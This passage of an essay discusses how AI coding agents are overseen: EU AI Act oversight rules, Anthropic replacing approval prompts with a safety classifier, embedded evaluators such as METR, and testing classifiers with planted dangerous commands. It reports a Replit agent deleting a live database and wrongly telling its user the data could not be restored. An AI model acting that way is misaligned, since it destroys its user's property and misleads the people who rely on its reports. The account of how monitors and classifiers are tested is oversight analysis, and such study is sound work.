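The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. A prompt that users click through could even count against a company, since the law requires effective oversight. Well-designed plan reviews and a reliable stop button might meet that requirement better.

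Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, though. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's results support this, since its testers did worse as they saw more prompts, and a warning about human psychology would not have changed that.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Checking separately should reduce the chance that both make the same mistake. But in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of its worst harm, the requirement doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

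The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A coding agent is not high-risk just because it writes code, so Article 14 isn't why coding agents began by asking for approval. It could, however, keep people involved when companies use agents for hiring or lending.

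### Evaluators inside the company

While Anthropic was removing people from approving individual actions, it was inviting outside evaluators to inspect its work as a whole. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

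Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. The argument is sound, even though Apollo wants to do this kind of work itself, because a test just before release can't prevent damage that has already happened.

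Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to the AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The last objection is the strongest, because a bank examiner works for the state and has legal powers, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

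The terms have improved since METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can still require some redactions but cannot veto publication, according to 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

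Unlike the human approver, these evaluators don't watch a particular agent or stand ready to stop it. Their work is closer to a safety inspector's than to an onboard monitor's. They could still make automated review more trustworthy by running their own planted tests and publishing the results, so that users wouldn't have to rely on the vendor's figures.

### Where the comparison with transport fails

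Many of an agent's mistakes can be undone, unlike a passenger's death on a railway. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent's messages said the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones, which protects users even if they approve prompts too quickly or without reading them. But some software actions are permanent, such as leaking a password or confidential records, and an approver or classifier matters most for those.

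Classifiers can also be tested much faster than crews. The European study of reduced crews tested nine crews in one experiment and five in the other. A company could run 30,000 planted dangerous commands through a classifier in a day. If the classifier caught them all, the rule of three would put its miss rate for commands of that kind below one in 10,000. The company would still learn little about how well the classifier catches kinds of danger that nobody had thought to plant.

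Agents also change quickly, so the evidence goes out of date. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by late November it ran by default on Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also changed the rules repeatedly. For example, the classifier used to block agents from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but it now generally allows this. A test of a coding agent may therefore describe a system that users no longer have, whereas an airline cockpit can stay much the same for decades. Anthropic can easily repeat the classifier's part of its study after every update.

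Status quo bias explains little of the history of permission prompts, because users and Anthropic both moved away from the old arrangement within months. Interests favoured removing the approver, whereas they had favoured keeping the locomotive firemen. No outside regulator applied an equivalence test. The first explanation fits the part of the job that remains, since users know what they intended and can weigh the consequences for their own organisation. But nobody has shown that they do this reliably when an agent prompts them.

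To test whether developers catch dangers that the classifier misses, Anthropic could plant dangerous steps in plans, in requests for production changes and in the prompts that follow repeated blocks. The developers would need to be working on projects they knew well, and each should see several planted dangers over a few weeks. Bringing the person back would be justified if developers caught many dangers that the classifier missed, but if they caught as few as the testers did, Anthropic would need a different safeguard for the riskiest actions.
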